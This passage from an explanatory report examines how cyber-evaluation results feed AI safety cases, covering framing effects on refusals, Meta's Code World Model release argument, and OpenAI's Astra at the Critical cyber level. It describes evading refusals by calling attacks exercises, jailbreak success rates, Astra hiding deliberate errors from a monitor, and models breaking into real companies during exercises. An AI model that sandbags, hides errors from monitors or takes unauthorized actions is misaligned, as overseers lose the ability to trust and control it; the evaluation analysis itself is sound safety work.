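The first of those barriers may not last. Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027, and these would run without a provider's filters or monitoring. He bases this on AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months.

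Evaluators could measure the effect of defenders by running the same range twice, once undefended and once with a security team that can investigate alerts and cut off the intruder. In April 2026, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. It warned that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models.

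## Arguing from test results that a model is or is not dangerous

After scoring a model on cyber evaluations, a developer has to decide whether to release it and how much protection to put around it. Some developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases date from 1965, when Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry.

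Two kinds of safety case use cyber scores. An inability argument is that a model is safe in some respect because it can't do the harmful thing. A safeguard argument is that refusals, filters and access limits will stop people from misusing a model that can do it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction between an inability case and a control case. A gap between a model's results under exercise framing and real-target framing can undermine either argument.

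### The premises of an inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public template for a cyber inability argument. It defines inability as a lack of capability "even absent any safeguards". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly requires that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Safety training is a safeguard, so a model's refusal to do a task doesn't show inability under either definition.

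The template starts from specific threats, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In its main example, someone with technical training but little knowledge of security uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a professional with one to three years' experience in security. It tests the model on two sets of CTF challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, as proxies for an attack that nobody can safely test. The threshold for each set depends on how well people of different skill levels do on it.

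In simplified form, the argument runs:

1. The model failed the proxy tasks.
2. It was trying to solve them.
3. The evaluators brought out its full ability.
4. The proxy tasks are no harder than the real attack.
5. Therefore, the model can't carry out the real attack.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If one is false, the argument fails, although the model might still be harmless. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, but suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. If the premises were independent, a developer that was 90% sure of each would be only 66% sure that all four were true.

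Framing can weaken every premise. Whether the model failed depends partly on how the evaluator counts refusals. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. Evaluators could get the same result by describing tasks in a way the model refuses and counting the refusals as failures. The template recommends outside review of the choice of tasks, and that review should also cover how the tasks are described.

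Exercise framing makes it more likely, but not certain, that the model was trying. The template considers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms for strategic reasons, but in 2024 its developers thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Two years later, OpenAI's monitor missed most of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate errors when the model was instructed to hide them. A model may also give up early just because the task resembles a crime, without any strategic motive.

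The template's other source of poor results is "prosaic underelicitation", meaning that evaluators made less effort to bring out the model's ability than a foreseeable attacker would. The template assumes, without offering evidence, that this and sandbagging cover all the important cases. A refusal that an attacker could get around fits the definition of prosaic underelicitation, but the template doesn't mention refusals. Listing refusals separately would be safer, because a developer could spend months improving the model's tools and still leave its refusals in place.

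The task description is also part of elicitation. For the most capable attackers, the template calls for evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task done well) until more work brings little improvement. An evaluator who has tried only real-target framing hasn't reached that point, since an attacker can try other descriptions.

Exercise framing usually supports the premise that the proxy tasks are no harder than the real attack, because a puzzle includes hints that a real target lacks. But an exercise may rule out methods that a criminal would use, so a model's failure on a puzzle is evidence only about the part of an attack that the puzzle imitates.

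### Why a pass shows more than a failure

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can exploit the bakery website's missing check on order numbers. For simplicity, assume that a model gets the flag if and only if it has this skill and tries. If the model gets the flag without cheating, the tester knows that it has the skill, even if it would have refused the same task under another description.

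A failure is harder to interpret. If a script records only whether the model got the flag, the chance that the model is able after one failure is:

P(able | failure) = (1 − a) / (2 − a)

Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is able to do a task. If an able model would attempt the task with 95% probability, as it might under exercise framing, one failure lowers the tester's estimate to about 5%. If it would attempt the task with only 10% probability, as it might under real-target framing, one failure lowers the estimate to about 47%, so the tester has learned almost nothing.

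Reading the transcript lets the tester set refusals aside, but weak effort can still produce a misleading failure under either framing.

Successful results also need checking. OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be inflated, because some of the flaws could have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI then built a version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

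ExploitGym, another benchmark in Astra's system card, guards against false passes. To pass, the model must retrieve a flag generated during the test, and a judge model must confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw.

An honest pass defeats the inability argument for that skill. It doesn't prove that the model could complete a real attack.

### Meta's argument for releasing Code World Model

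Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the company's reasons for releasing Code World Model (CWM), which writes and reasons about code. CWM is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it without Meta's filters and retrain it. An argument for its safety therefore can't rely on refusals or account bans.

The report considers two threats from Meta's policy on catastrophic risks:

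- "Cyber 1" is an automated attack, from start to finish, on a company-sized network that follows best security practice.
- "Cyber 2" is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them.

Meta compared CWM with three other open-weight models: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. Meta's hacking tasks all used exercise framing. Each model had ten 15-minute attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

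| Test | CWM | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench puzzles solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7–11 |
| Hack The Box practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of steps completed on those machines | 41% | 42–54% |
| Private software-exploitation challenges solved, out of 12 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Multiple-choice cybersecurity questions answered correctly | 64% | 61–71% |

Meta concluded that CWM's cyber abilities were similar to or below those of the other models and rated the risk "moderate". It judged the release unlikely to add meaningfully to the cyber risk from models already available.

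This is a weaker claim than saying that CWM lacks dangerous skills, because the model could have some and still add little to what attackers already have. It also doesn't establish that the existing models are safe. A series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could all pass this kind of comparison while the total risk grew.

The Hack The Box results are the best evidence that CWM couldn't carry out a Cyber 1 attack. Meta told the models what kinds of flaws the machines had and which steps to complete. When a model failed a step, it received the correct result and could go on to the next. Even with this help, no model fully compromised a machine. But the test used only ten machines, and a model able to compromise 26% of similar machines would still fail on all ten about 5% of the time.

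Meta acknowledges that it didn't test CWM in a full corporate environment with realistic login systems, security software and defenders. This would be a serious gap if the model had passed the tests on single machines. But it failed those even with a lot of help, and a defended network would probably have been harder.

The lack of malicious fine-tuning is a bigger problem. Meta didn't retrain CWM to remove refusals or improve its attacks, because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. But one expert could retrain an open-weight model and share the result with people without that expertise. Meta cites a 2024 project that took minutes to remove the safety training from Llama 3, one of Meta's earlier models. Meta says it plans to include fine-tuning in future evaluations.

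The models had only two basic tools, a command line and Python, which Meta says may have led the tests to understate their abilities. Meta also noticed that some models, such as gpt-oss-120b, sometimes described how to solve a puzzle in general terms without carrying out the steps, possibly because of safety training. This makes Meta's conclusion more cautious if it lowers a comparison model's score, because CWM then looks more dangerous by comparison, but less cautious if it lowers CWM's own score.

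The report gives refusal rates for the multiple-choice tests but not for the hacking tasks. CWM refused only 0.12% of the multiple-choice cyber questions, so refusals probably don't explain its low scores. But a model that answers questions about hacking may still refuse to carry out an attack, so a count of refusals on the hacking tasks would have been better evidence.

Meta's comparison was also out of date by the time of the report in May 2026, because it compared CWM with models from 2025. The open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 86% on Cybench in mid-2026, though with different agent software. Meta was therefore probably right that CWM added little to the risk from open models. Meta's tests give less support to the claim that a retrained CWM with better tools would be harmless.

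### When a developer can no longer claim inability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI hadn't yet confirmed the capability, but it could no longer argue that Astra was safe because the model lacked it. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level.

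A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A developer has to rule out both conditions to show that a model is below the Critical level, but needs evidence for only one to show that the model has reached it.

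By then, OpenAI had stopped using its internal CTF test because scores were too high to distinguish between new models. It gave Astra widely used software in a laboratory, with the source code and standard research tools. Experts supervised for safety but couldn't suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a browser, but experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. Astra also found flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary account, again within 12 hours.

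Irregular's results were less alarming. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's and OpenAI's results can both be right, because a model can fail against some targets and succeed against others. Irregular's result still matters for the first condition, which refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI's detailed account covers one browser and one operating system, so concluding that the model met this condition required some judgement. Given the consequences of being wrong, treating the model as Critical was reasonable.

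### How framing affects a safeguard argument

OpenAI accepts that Astra has dangerous cyber skills, so its case for release rests on safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test such a case. A team of testers tries to get harmful help from the protected model, and the developer records how long it takes them. The developer then estimates how many potential attackers would be willing to spend that long.

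In a simplified, invented example, 1,000 people want to carry out a certain attack:

| Situation | Days needed for the attack | People willing to spend that long | Increase over no AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 100 | 20 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 10 | 300 | 280 |
| Safeguards that take 60 days to evade | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| Safeguards that a false description evades in an hour | About 10 | About 300 | About 280 |

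The last row shows how the framing gap can undermine a safeguard argument. A model may refuse every request that openly targets a real company, but that refusal offers little protection if an attacker can get the same help by calling the attack an exercise. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly thirty organisations in which the attackers relied partly on this kind of pretext.

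Testers' requests need to describe tasks in the ways attackers might. Clymer and colleagues state as a premise that the test requests represent what real users would ask. Other premises are that the testers are at least as capable as the attackers and that the model behaves in the test as it would after release. To check the effect of framing, developers could compare requests that differ only in the introduction, as Linder and colleagues did. If the model agrees to one version and refuses the other, the developer should count the request as one the model will fulfil.

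Refusals under real-target framing still have some value because they stop people who don't disguise what they want, and a series of refused requests can draw attention to an account. Other safeguards may also catch a disguised request. For example, a misuse classifier that judges only the technical content of an answer would block the same exploit whether the request described a capture-the-flag exercise or a real target.

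In OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of getting past the model at least once, though not necessarily past the classifiers. The true figure could be higher or lower, because attempts aren't independent and new prompts may work better or worse.

A model passes OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts the attacker is allowed.

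OpenAI expects that some broadly effective ways around its safeguards will always exist, and aims to make them hard to find. Its own searches found new ones that got a model to help with exploits, and it added protections against them. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. OpenAI reports that part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard type of chip. That figure indicates how thoroughly OpenAI searched, but doesn't estimate how long an attacker would need.

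That estimate also depends on who the attacker is. Clymer and colleagues' example covers only inexperienced people with less than $30,000, while OpenAI's threat model includes well-resourced groups that could spend far longer on the search.

A safeguard argument can also go out of date as attackers learn. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers keep testing after release and act before the estimated risk crosses a set limit. They use one month as an example of how long a fix might take. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

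Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that stronger safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Refusing every request described as an exercise would also shut out students and professional testers.

Besides addressing misuse, OpenAI's safeguard argument for Astra has to show that the model won't attack systems on its own initiative and that monitoring will catch it if it does. Framing matters for these claims too, even though an attacker's false description isn't the main concern, because Anthropic's models broke into real companies while following honest instructions for an exercise. Developers therefore need to test for unauthorized actions under both capture-the-flag and real-target framings.

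### Reading the two results together

The table applies when the model received the same task under both framings, an evaluator read the transcripts, and any solution was reached without cheating.

| Exercise framing | Real-target framing | What the results support | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves | Solves | The model has the skill, and its refusals did not prevent this attack | Test the released product with all its safeguards on, and check whether the model thought the target was real |
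| Solves | Refuses | The model has the skill, and its refusal may depend on the description | Have testers try to get the same help under other descriptions, with and without the classifiers |
| Solves | Tries and fails | The model has the skill, but hints or greater effort may have helped it in the exercise | Repeat both versions with equal hints and compare the effort |
| Tries and fails | Refuses | There is some evidence of inability, all of it from the exercise | Improve the tools, budget and prompts, and test a helpful-only version |
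| Tries and fails | Tries and fails | There is better evidence of inability, if the model made a full effort | Fine-tune the model, and check that the task is no harder than the real attack |
| Refuses | Refuses | The results don't show whether the model has the skill | Test a helpful-only version |
| Refuses | Tries and fails | There is weak evidence of inability, and the exercise description did not do its job | Find out why the model refused, then test a helpful-only version |
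| Refuses, or tries and fails | Solves | The model has the skill, and the exercise alone would have hidden it | Repeat both versions to rule out chance, then test the released product |
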